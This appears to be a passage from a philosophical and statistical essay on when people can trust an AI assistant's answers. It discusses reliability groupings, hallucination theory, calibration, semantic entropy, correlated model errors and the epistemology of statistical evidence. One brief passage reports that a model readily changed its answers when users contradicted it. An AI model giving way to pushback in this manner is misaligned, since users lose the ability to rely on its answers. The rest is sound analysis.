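The restriction to similar contents matters because image-recognition programs recognize some objects well, such as teapots and hammers, and others badly, such as screens and printers. Buijsman would count both the cases in which the program reports a hammer and those in which it misses one. Counting the misses is a mistake for someone deciding whether to believe a claim. In the Bayes example, the assistant's reassurances are right 99.9% of the time. Adding the 490 safe pairs that it wrongly warned about lowers the figure to 94.9% on the simplest way of counting. Those errors matter to someone evaluating the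 assistant, but they were all warnings, so they don't bear on whether a user who has just read "safe" should believe it.

Buijsman adds that success within the range must not be an accident. In an example from David Henderson and Terence Horgan, Fortuna has seen one barn in her life, which was yellow, and now takes every yellow building for a barn. She happens to be in a district full of fake barns, where every yellow building is a real barn. Her method works there by luck, so it does not justify her beliefs. A program trained on many similar cases does not depend on such luck, although Buijsman leaves a full account of the difference to later work.

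### Finer types of process

A critic could accept all this and still count every use of a process, but describe the process more narrowly, as "believing this software about white men's faces" instead of "believing this software". Buijsman replies that the leading solutions to the generality problem do not allow this narrower description. One solution defines the process type by the believer's evidence, which in every case is only that the software gave this output. Another uses ordinary people's descriptions, and they would say only that the user believed the computer. A third uses the believer's mental steps, which are the same whichever face is in the photograph.

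James Beebe's solution produces finer types by dividing a type for as long as some factor affects the success rate, but it can divide too far. Suppose someone multiplies pairs of equal positive whole numbers by adding them, which gives the right answer only for 2 × 2. Narrowing the range of numbers improves the success rate, so Beebe's rule keeps narrowing it until only 2 × 2 is left, and the method counts as perfectly reliable for that problem. Applied everywhere, the rule sorts beliefs into types that contain only true ones and types that contain only false ones, so every true belief would be justified and every false one unjustified.

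Buijsman's reply succeeds against these four accounts, but it does not show that finer types cannot work. Buijsman doubts that anyone can find a principled way to count some of the factors that affect accuracy and ignore the rest. But a measure of similarity has to do the same thing, counting the shape of a face, for instance, and ignoring the day of the week. If a good measure exists, the critic can use it to define the type as "believing this software about inputs this similar to the actual one", and the two theories would then agree about every belief.

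Buijsman's measure is an advance because it selects similar cases without looking at whether the system got them right. This prevents the collapse, because the measure counts 3 × 3 as similar to 2 × 2, and adding gives the wrong answer for 3 × 3. But the reliability estimate then depends on which cases the measure counts as similar.

### Who decides what is similar

For data in columns, such as loan applications, Buijsman points to an existing formula:

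distance = Σ (difference between the two cases on a feature) / (typical spread of that feature)

Dividing each difference by the feature's typical spread stops features with large numbers from dominating the distance. If two applicants' ages differ by 10 years and the typical spread is 10, age adds 1 to the distance. If their incomes differ by £10,000 and the typical spread is £20,000, income adds only 0.5. Somebody still has to choose the features and decide how large a distance is too large. Buijsman says only that the range should be fairly large but not too large, and should cover plausible changes to the input.

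Questions in ordinary language are harder to group. Two questions about combining drugs may differ only in the name of one drug, yet one combination may be harmless and the other deadly. A developer could group the user's question with all medical questions and report 95% accuracy, while a critic could group it with other questions about drug combinations and report 70%. Both would be following Buijsman's proposal, since it does not specify which features count.

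This falls short of Conee and Feldman's first requirement, which allows some vagueness but not a free choice in each case. Evaluators could limit that freedom by fixing the groups before they see any results, which would remove the temptation to pick a flattering group afterwards. For medicines, pharmacists could define the groups, perhaps by how the body breaks the drugs down, and the developer could publish the accuracy for each group.

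Even when experts group similar questions together, the groups may not match the system's weaknesses. One image-recognition program mistook a dragonfly on a yellow shovel for a banana, and no naturalist would have grouped that picture with fruit. A useful measure of similarity therefore has to reflect what causes AI systems to make mistakes as well as what makes two questions seem alike to a person.

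### Why errors cluster around rare facts

One such factor is how often a fact appeared in the text a language model learned from. Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem about this for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern and can't be worked out from other facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model should state false birthdays at least about 20% of the time after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word.

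We can learn about the model's errors from the facts it saw only once, using a method Alan Turing devised to estimate how much a sample has missed. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 people's birthdays appear only once. So many single mentions suggest that the text missed many other people. By Turing's estimate, about 200 in every 1,000 further mentions would concern someone new. The model has no information about those people's birthdays, so if it answers anyway, it will nearly always be wrong, because only one of 365 dates is right for each person.

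The proof relies on a link between producing true statements and recognising them. A language model gives every possible statement a probability, so it can serve as a crude test of truth that accepts statements whose probability exceeds some threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice this test's error rate on an even mixture of true and false statements. The test must make errors on birthdays missing from the training text, because nothing distinguishes the true ones from the false ones. The model must therefore produce false statements too, even if all its training text was true.

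Country capitals, by contrast, appear so often in the training text that the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong. A single accuracy figure for "factual questions" could therefore average near-perfect answers about capitals with very poor ones about the birthdays of obscure people.

The theorem applies only to models before the later training that teaches them to admit ignorance. A model that always answered "I don't know" would state no false birthdays. The theorem also assumes that the model's probabilities match the training text in a certain average sense, which the first stage of training encourages. A model that can search the web may find a fact that it saw only once or never in training. How often a fact appears in the training text also doesn't explain every error. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, yet models have often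 made up references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a worse way to store titles than a database.

Drug interactions fall between capitals and birthdays. Thousands of leaflets and web pages discuss the best-known ones, while an unusual interaction may appear in a single case report. But interactions are not arbitrary, so a model that has learned how two drugs work may be able to infer what happens when someone takes both. The user can at least consider how much people have probably written about the two medicines. If one of them is new or rarely prescribed, an average accuracy measured mostly on common medicines is probably too optimistic. Sparse coverage is also a likely reason ChatGPT did so much worse on the more obscure of Magnus's two topics.

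### No guarantee for every single case

Better groups make the success rate more relevant to the user's question, but statisticians have found that essentially no method can give a guarantee for each individual case that holds for any kind of data.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, consider a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, for example by 10 to 15 units. A guarantee that 95% of these statements will be true on average is easy to get, using a method called split conformal prediction:

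1. Fit any prediction model to the records of one group of past patients.
2. Use it to predict the results of another group, say 999 patients, and rank the sizes of its errors.
3. Take the 950th smallest error. If it is 6 units, give each new patient a range of 6 units either side of the model's prediction.

If the new patient comes from the same population, the model's error for that patient is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 950. This is true even if the model is poor, although the ranges will then be wide.

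But the guarantee covers patients as a whole. If 5% of patients were under 25, the doctor could be wrong about all of them and right about everyone else, and the guarantee would still hold.

A patient would rather have a 95% guarantee for people with exactly their age, history and symptoms. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that this is impossible in any useful form. When patients' details can vary continuously, a method that gave such a guarantee for all possible data would have to produce ranges that are infinitely wide on average. This is because, without assumptions about the data, we cannot rule out that results change abruptly at exactly this patient's combination of details, which no earlier patient shared.

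Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, that the 95% hold within every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. A crude way to meet it is to ensure that no more than 0.5% of all statements are false. Then even if all the false ones fall within a single tenth of the patients, no more than 5% of that tenth receive one. But a doctor who may be wrong only once in 200 times has to give very wide ranges. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than this crude one, because "every group" includes countless strange groups that nobody would think of.

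The assistant's claim is either true or false, so the user wants the probability that it is true rather than a range of values. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) establishes a similar limit for such probabilities. Without assumptions about the data, an interval that is sure to be valid cannot be narrower than a certain width. Language model researchers have accepted these limits. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) describes a way to filter false claims out of a model's answers, but the method guarantees a success rate only within groups such as topics or types of user.

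The proofs don't rule out knowledge about a single case, because they cover only methods that assume nothing about the data, and people usually know something about it. If we can assume that similar cases have similar results, a large enough sample supports conclusions about individual cases. Buijsman's proposal also relies on this assumption. For the two medicines, the 950 correct answers cannot justify the assumption, so the justification has to come from pharmacology and from experience of how language models fail.

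### Guarantees for many groups at once

Useful guarantees become possible again when someone lists the groups in advance and the list is not too complicated. Barber and colleagues show this for groups of patients who resemble one another on a chosen measure. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to prevent discrimination by algorithms. It provides a similar guarantee for probabilities.

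A program that assigns probabilities to claims is calibrated if those probabilities match how often the claims are true. For example, 80% of the claims it gives a probability of 80% are true. It is multicalibrated if this also holds approximately within each of many groups, which may overlap. Ordinary calibration can hide serious unfairness. Suppose a lender gives every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average. That probability is perfectly calibrated for the community as a whole, but much too low for the members who could easily repay. If those members form one of the groups, the lender must raise their probability to be multicalibrated.

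The method works by repeated correction. Suppose a separate program estimates the probability that each of the assistant's 1,000 test answers is right, and starts by giving every answer 95%.

1. On average this is correct. But only 70% of the 40 answers about combinations were right, so the program lowers those to 70% and raises the other 960 to 96%.
2. The 120 answers about the user's first medicine now have an average of about 95%, while 97.5% of them were right. The program raises all 120 by 2.6 percentage points.
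3. The averages for all the answers, for combinations and for the first medicine are now each within a point of the truth, so the program stops.

The program's estimate for an answer about taking the first medicine with another one ends up at about 73%. Its estimates agree with both groups' averages, so there is no need to choose between 70% and 97.5%. The 73% is very rough because there are only 40 questions about combinations. Full multicalibration needs many more questions, because it also checks each level of probability within each group.

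The program must eventually run out of large corrections to make, because each correction lowers the average squared difference between the estimates and the results (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), and that average can't fall below zero. For instance, lowering the estimates for the 40 answers about combinations reduces the average from 0.0475 to 0.0450.

The method handles many groups much better than small ones. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues first give a crude bound, which they later improve. Under that first bound, squaring the number of groups only doubles the data needed, but halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 64. A program must also be able to identify the groups from the data. Protecting every possible group would require perfect predictions, which no small sample can provide.

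Researchers have begun to apply this to language models. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) uses it on the individual claims in long answers, and warns that estimates can be perfectly calibrated overall and badly wrong for some groups. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that predicts hallucinations. If medicine is one of its groups, its predictions are trustworthy on average across medical questions. That would not be enough for the user with the two medicines, since an average over medical questions is what the assistant's score already provides. Combinations of medicines would have to be a group too. (Such programs estimate reliability from outside, and whether an assistant's own statements of confidence deserve belief is a separate question.)

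Two programs might each be correct on average for every group on the list and still disagree about individual answers. Roth and Tolbert describe a way to settle most such disagreements. An evaluator collects all the cases in which the first program's estimate is much higher than the second's and checks how often the claims were true. The programs' average estimates for these cases differ, so at least one must be wrong. The evaluator corrects it, does the same for cases in which the second estimate is higher, and repeats the process. By their illustrative calculation, which leaves out constant factors, about 34,000 cases would be enough to bring two reasonably good programs within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases.

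A hospital that relies on thousands of predictions could do this. It would help the user less, because the case of these two medicines may be among the remaining 5%. Even if two programs agree, that does not prove that either has the right probability for a single answer. Roth and Tolbert accept that no amount of data solves the problem for one individual. If the program reports 73%, the user learns that about 73 in 100 similar answers are right, and the people who drew up the groups decided which answers count as similar.

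## Confidence statements, repeated answers and agreement between systems

The 70% accuracy on combinations of medicines stays the same whether the assistant has good information about these two medicines or is guessing. To help tell which, the user could ask the assistant how sure it is, ask the same question several times, or ask other chatbots. The results can differ from claim to claim, so they may separate good answers from bad ones within a group. The limits on guarantees for single cases still apply, because we can only learn how reliable "90% sure" answers are by counting how often such answers have been right.

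### Stated and computed confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one, and users can usually do only that. Testers can also compute a figure from the probabilities a language model gives to possible next words. On a multiple-choice question, they use the probability of the letter the model chose. For a free-text answer, they can ask the model whether the answer is true and use the probability it gives to the word "true". *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with these word probabilities in GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1. The two were about equally well calibrated, and stated confidence was often slightly better.

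To check how well calibrated a model's confidence is, testers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's confidence with its accuracy. Suppose the assistant stated one of three levels of confidence for each of its 1,000 test answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 693 | 99% | 0 points |
| 90% | 200 | 180 | 90% | 0 points |
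| 80% | 100 | 77 | 77% | 3 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which weights each bin's gap by its share of the answers:

0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 percentage points

This calibration is excellent and useful. Someone who believed only the answers with 99% confidence would be wrong 1% of the time instead of 5%, but would also reject 257 right answers.

But each row is still an average. Suppose all 40 answers about combinations of medicines are in the 90% row. Of these, 28 (70%) were right, as were 152 (95%) of the other 160, so the row as a whole was right on 180 of 200, or 90%. When the assistant gives 90% confidence that the two medicines are safe together, its record on combinations therefore supports only 70%, even though it is almost perfectly calibrated overall.

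In real models, accuracy at the same stated confidence can differ far more between subjects. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-4o for answers and confidence on several sets of questions. Without supporting evidence, it was about 92% confident on both trivia and school arithmetic problems, but it got 94% of the trivia right and 24% of the arithmetic. Models do much better at arithmetic when they can work through the steps. When the researchers gave models stronger evidence, for example from a more authoritative source, stated confidence rose but accuracy did not always rise with it.

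### Measurements on recent models

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic questions from law school admission tests and underconfident on easier science questions. Psychologists have long known of this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

Michael and colleagues varied the difficulty of a question without changing its subject. They had models guess the age at which someone of a given sex and minimum age would die, then state how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years. Official life tables supplied the true probability. For guesses within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence rose as the range widened, but by less than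 the true probability did. The five models that the companies market as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 15.0 for the others.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and result, on which lower is better. Guessing among four options with 25% confidence earns 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both at 0.103.

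ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. But a tie to three decimal places is weak evidence for that, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The models that scored worse than a guesser despite reasonable accuracy are better evidence that the two can come apart.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors of 12 or 13 percentage points on a task of filling gaps in proofs for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the models tested. Most of the others were badly overconfident when they expressed high confidence, whereas GPT-5.2's error at its highest confidence level was less than one point.

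Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on 41 questions about financial documents, asking each question three times. When GPT-5.6-sol had only the relevant documents, its average confidence was 98.5% and 82.9% of its answers were right. It gave all 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%, so its confidence statements were almost no help in finding the wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on its most confident answers, with 94.8% right at an average confidence of 94.5%. But among 20 answers with confidence in the eighties, only 65% were right. The test was small. Sánchez also found that the grader had rejected some correct answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so the true gap between GPT-5.6-sol's confidence and its accuracy is probably smaller.

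### Calibration without discrimination

If the assistant attached 95% to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated on its test, but the user would learn only its average accuracy. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, therefore distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This chance is 50% for useless confidence, 100% for perfect discrimination, and about 82% for the assistant's three bins.

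In the research that Yona and colleagues reviewed, this measure of discrimination was mostly between 70% and 85% for factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model that scored 71% on this measure and got a quarter of its answers wrong. Cutting its error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers also meant withholding 52% of the correct ones. With a score of 85%, about 28% of the correct answers were still withheld. Penalties for wrong answers can encourage a model to abstain more often, but discrimination determines whether it withholds correct answers or wrong ones.

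### How people read confident wording

Most chatbot answers come without a numerical confidence estimate, so people infer confidence from the wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o with the models' normal explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Like the user with the two medicines, most participants had no expertise in the subjects.

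On multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. They could also barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates scored 59% to 60% on this discrimination, compared with 75% to 78% for confidence computed from the models' probabilities. So the probabilities contained useful information that was missing from the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

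In another experiment, the answers began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their estimates of whether the answers were correct accordingly. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's computed confidence, and found that people's estimates in those cases were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. They reanalysed existing responses and did not test a redesigned chatbot, and participants' own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. The models are also old, although there is little reason to think people have since become much better at reading explanations.

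Yona and colleagues want developers to train models to match their wording to their uncertainty, so that "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. That would be more informative than a uniformly confident tone, but a model that makes the same mistake every time would still sound confident about it.

### Asking the same question again

A user can also test for this directly by repeating the question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned the idea into a measurement:

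1. Ask the model the same question ten times, allowing its normal random variation.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

In its simplest form, the calculation is:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If the assistant says "safe" all ten times, the entropy is 0. If it says "safe" seven times and "not safe" three times, the entropy is 0.61, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups. High entropy means the answer may be arbitrary.

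Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy had an average discrimination of 79%, compared with 69% for a method that treated different wordings as different answers. The main drawback was the computation needed to generate so many answers, which later work has reduced. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates the same quantity from a model's internal activity, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) offers a statistical estimate that takes much less computation. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes a different entropy score that needs only one answer. Across eight question sets and ten models, this score performed about as well as methods that need several answers.

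A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors, as when a model sometimes names one target for the drug sotorasib and sometimes another. Farquhar and colleagues say the method does not catch errors a model makes consistently, for instance because the model has learned a common misconception. If the assistant learned from an outdated leaflet that the two medicines are safe together, it may say so ten times out of ten. The entropy would then be 0, as it would be for a well-known truth.

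On hard questions, models often repeat the same wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed results from 53 participants in a graduate course who asked models each question 50 times. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. When participants told it to reason step by step, 28% of its highly consistent answers were wrong.

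More consistent answers still tended to be right more often in every combination of model, prompt and question set, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. The 48% comes from very hard questions and a 2025 model, so applying it to everyday questions would be a mistake. But in an exploratory check of three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, Ding found similar overconfidence in the most capable one.

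### Whether an answer survives a challenge

People often challenge a chatbot's answer by asking "Are you sure?" or telling it that it is wrong. *Certainty robustness* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's answers were stable under such challenges, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answers very easily when explicitly contradicted. If a model changes its answer whenever someone contradicts it, the change is poor evidence that the first answer was wrong.

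In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tried to measure which answers are likely to change. They adapted the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's idea that a belief is stable if it stays probable given anything else the believer does not reject. A model might assign equal probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The claim that Oslo is in Norway would then be less stable than the claim about Paris.

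Dies and colleagues trained a separate program to estimate, from a model's internal activity, how strongly the model supports a statement. They counted a statement as a belief if the program classified it as true for the model. To measure the stability of a belief P, they paired it with each other statement x that the model does not reject, in the form "Given x, P". Stability is the share of these pairs in which support for P stays above the threshold for belief. If this happens with 71 of 100 other statements, P's stability is 0.71.

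That was the typical average for claims about which conditions a medicine treats, compared with 0.88 for the locations of cities. Dies and colleagues also challenged the models repeatedly about claims that had equal support when considered alone. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, the less stable claims moved more. Confidence in a single claim therefore doesn't fully predict how the model will behave as a conversation continues. But these experiments show which claims resist pressure, not which are true, and a false claim that fits well with a model's other errors could be very stable.

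The 12 models also tended to have the same weak points. After allowing for how strongly each model supported each claim, Dies and colleagues found that 99% of pairs of models had positively correlated stability scores. Some of this correlation may come from the claims themselves or from using the same measurement method for every model.

### When several systems agree

Shared weaknesses matter to someone who consults several chatbots. Suppose the user asks three systems, each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and all three say that the medicines are safe together. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.9³ = 72.9% of questions and all wrong on 0.1³ = 0.1%. When they agree, the chance that they are right is:

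0.729 / (0.729 + 0.001) = 99.9%

Now suppose all three fail together on 8% of questions, perhaps because the same outdated leaflet was in all their training text, and otherwise err independently. Each system still gets 10% wrong overall, so it gets about 2.2% (0.02/0.92) of the remaining questions wrong. All three are right on 0.92 × 0.978³ = 86.1% of questions and all wrong on about 8.0%. When they agree, they are right 86.1/94.1 = 91.5% of the time, hardly better than the 90% for one system alone.

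| Questions on which all three fail together | How often all three agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| None, apart from coincidence | 73.0% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 78.0% | 97.4% |
| 5% | 85.8% | 94.2% |
| 8% | 94.1% | 91.5% |

In the 8% case, a two-to-one split is better evidence than agreement. The majority is then right 97.8% of the time, because a split shows that the question is not one that all three systems get wrong. Real questions don't divide so neatly into two kinds, but a reader who doesn't know how often the systems fail together should not put much weight on their agreement.

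Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even ones from different companies, which suggests that shared errors may not disappear as systems improve.

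Two systems that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question give the same answer, so the value of their agreement as evidence depends on how often they are wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%, 95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), so any three of them must have failed together on at least 5.2% of the problems. In other tests, all the models failed on 7.9% of programming tasks and 12.7% of GPQA questions without answer options. Some of these failures may be errors in the answer key, which would cause correct answers to be marked wrong. On open questions, the models may also give different wrong answers, and their disagreement would at least warn the user.

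Chen also shows that comparing systems two at a time cannot reveal how often they all fail together. Suppose three systems each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and each pair is wrong together on 5%. If every pair fails on the same 5%, the three systems are right 94% of the time when they all agree. If each pair fails on a different 5%, at least one system is right on every question, so the three are always right when they all agree.

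Choosing chatbots from different companies may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In one set of tests, Gorbett and colleagues read 15 models' judgements from their internal activity and found that pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. For two models that each accept 10% of false claims, this would lower the chance that both accept a given false claim from 4.2% to 3.3%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The measured benefit was about as small, and it disappeared with another way of reading the judgements. When they used the models' written answers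 instead, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, though half of all the claims in such a test were false. They also cite Kohli's finding that nine leading models used as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

One of their checks needs no answer key. The user could ask whether the medicines are safe together and then, in a new conversation, whether they are dangerous together. A chatbot that says yes both times must be wrong once. But a chatbot that consistently says they are safe passes the check whether or not it is right.

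Stated confidence, repeated answers and agreement between systems can also fail on the same questions. Ding found that GPT models and the two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, including answers they repeated consistently. If the assistant answers "safe" ten times with 99% confidence and two other chatbots agree, the user can't treat these as separate evidence, because one widely copied mistake could have produced them all.

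## Whether a high probability is enough for knowledge

Suppose the developer has improved the assistant, a pharmacy chain has tested it on its customers' own questions, and the evidence now gives a 99% probability that the two medicines are safe together. Suppose also that they are. The user then has a true belief and strong evidence for it, but many philosophers would deny that the user knows the medicines are safe together.

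A well-supported belief can be true by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives an example from Bertrand Russell: someone looks at a clock that shows noon. It is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person has good reason to trust the clock and is right about the time, but doesn't know that it is noon. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, whose 1963 paper convinced most of them that knowledge requires more than justified true belief.

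### Lotteries and lawsuits

Luck can prevent a true belief from being knowledge even when nothing has malfunctioned. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) describes Alfred, who learns that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery. Alfred concludes from Bert's 95% chance of losing that Bert will lose, and he turns out to be right, but it still seems wrong to say that he knew. Even if Bert held one ticket in a million, Alfred would not know before the draw that it would lose.

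The difference matters when Alfred gives advice. Suppose he tells Bert, "I know you are going to lose," and Bert throws the tickets away. Bert would assume that Alfred had inside information, perhaps that the draw was rigged. If Alfred had only worked out the odds, Bert could fairly complain, even if the tickets did lose. Thomson concludes that people who say "I know" should be more or less sure they have a guarantee, and surer the more their listener stands to lose. A user who told an elderly parent "I know these are safe together" would take on the same responsibility.

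Courts are also reluctant to rely on probability alone. In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, Martin Smith describes a case in which a bus forced a Massachusetts driver into a parked car in 1941. She could not identify the bus, but only one company ran a line on that street, so the bus probably belonged to that company. A civil court is supposed to find a company liable if it is more likely than not to have caused the harm. She still lost, and lost again on appeal, where the judge said that the "mathematical chances" were not enough.

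Thomson's criminal example has higher odds. Tice and Simonson independently shoot at a man named Summers. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills Summers. The probability that it came from Tice's gun is 95%. In a survey of judges, more than two thirds translated "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability of 95% or less, but most people would hesitate to convict Tice of murder rather than attempted murder.

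This is puzzling because people readily accept other evidence that is no more likely to be right. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two people with lottery tickets. One knows only that the ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The other's ticket had a one-in-a-thousand chance, but its owner has since read in the newspaper that different numbers won. Allowing for misprints, the chance that it won is now also one in a million. Yet only the newspaper reader seems to know that their ticket lost. Similarly, a court might well accept the word of an eyewitness who is right 70% of the time, but it would not hold the Blue Bus Company liable merely because the company owns 70% of the local buses.

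The assistant's answer resembles both kinds of evidence. A user who infers that this answer must be right because 99% of such answers are is reasoning much like Alfred. But the answer is also a report about these two medicines, just as the newspaper's report was about the winning numbers.

Thomson thought the difference was causal. If a witness says that a red cab caused an accident, the cab's being red would explain the testimony, but the number of red cabs in town has no such connection with the accident. Statistics can sometimes have a causal connection, though. If a firm's workforce has a very different racial make-up from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the make-up and the firm's rejection of a particular applicant. Later philosophers have tried to explain the difference by what would have happened, or what would need explaining, if the belief had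 been false.

### Sensitivity

Enoch and colleagues call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. Suppose a Red Bus had caused the accident. The Blue Bus Company would still have owned 70% of the buses, so a court that relied on this figure would still have found it liable. An eyewitness would probably have reported a red bus, and a court that relied on this testimony would have decided differently. Similarly, someone who relies on the odds would believe their lottery ticket lost even if it had won, while someone who read the result in a newspaper would probably have learned that it won.

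Sensitivity can distinguish between AI systems even when the reassurances of each are nearly always right, as with the three in the earlier example about harmful pairs. The program that called every pair safe would have given the same answer if the user's medicines had interacted, so a belief based on it is insensitive. The assistant that caught 95% of the harmful pairs would probably have warned the user. The one that caught half of them would have had an even chance of giving a false reassurance. These figures are averages, so an assistant that catches most interactions may still always miss this one.

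Smith objects that sensitivity depends on facts the believer may have no access to. Suppose an eyewitness truthfully reports seeing a Blue Bus but has a secret grudge against the company and would have blamed it whatever colour the bus was. Her testimony is insensitive, but a court that knows nothing of the grudge is still right to accept it. Conversely, statistical evidence can be sensitive. Suppose 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot and only one has paid. Joe, one of the 100, stole his on impulse. If he hadn't stolen it, he would have gone home without one, and nobody would have had any evidence against him. The evidence is therefore sensitive, but a court should not convict Joe just because 99 of the 100 were thieves.

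Enoch and colleagues claim only that sensitivity makes a belief better, other things being equal, and they leave open whether knowledge requires it. But Smith's objection does show that sensitivity is a poor test for someone deciding what to believe. Like the court, the user of an AI system has an answer but cannot tell whether it would have been different if the facts had been different.

### Normic support

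Smith proposes a test that depends only on the evidence. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, it would take more explanation for the claim to be false than for it to be true. If ticket 72 won a lottery with 100 tickets, that would need no special explanation, since one ticket had to win. It would also need no special explanation if Joe turned out to be the one customer who had paid. But if an eyewitness swears that she saw Joe steal a television and he didn't, something must have gone wrong, such as her lying or mistaking someone else for him. Her testimony therefore gives normic support to the claim that Joe is a thief, while the figure of 99 in 100 does not, even if it makes his guilt more probable.

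Smith adds that putting a percentage on testimony does not turn it into merely statistical evidence. An eyewitness's report is still testimony after researchers have measured how accurate the eyewitness is. So a 99% success rate does not by itself make the assistant's answer like the odds on a lottery ticket.

Whether the assistant's answer has normic support seems to depend on the question. If hundreds of leaflets discuss a common pair of medicines and the assistant still gets it wrong, the mistake needs an explanation, such as an error that the leaflets share. If the assistant has almost no information about a rare pair and says "safe" in seven attempts out of ten, a wrong answer needs no more explanation than an unlucky draw. The same is true when a model guesses a birthday it never learned. Some of an assistant's answers could therefore have normic support while others lack it, although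 they look the same to the user.

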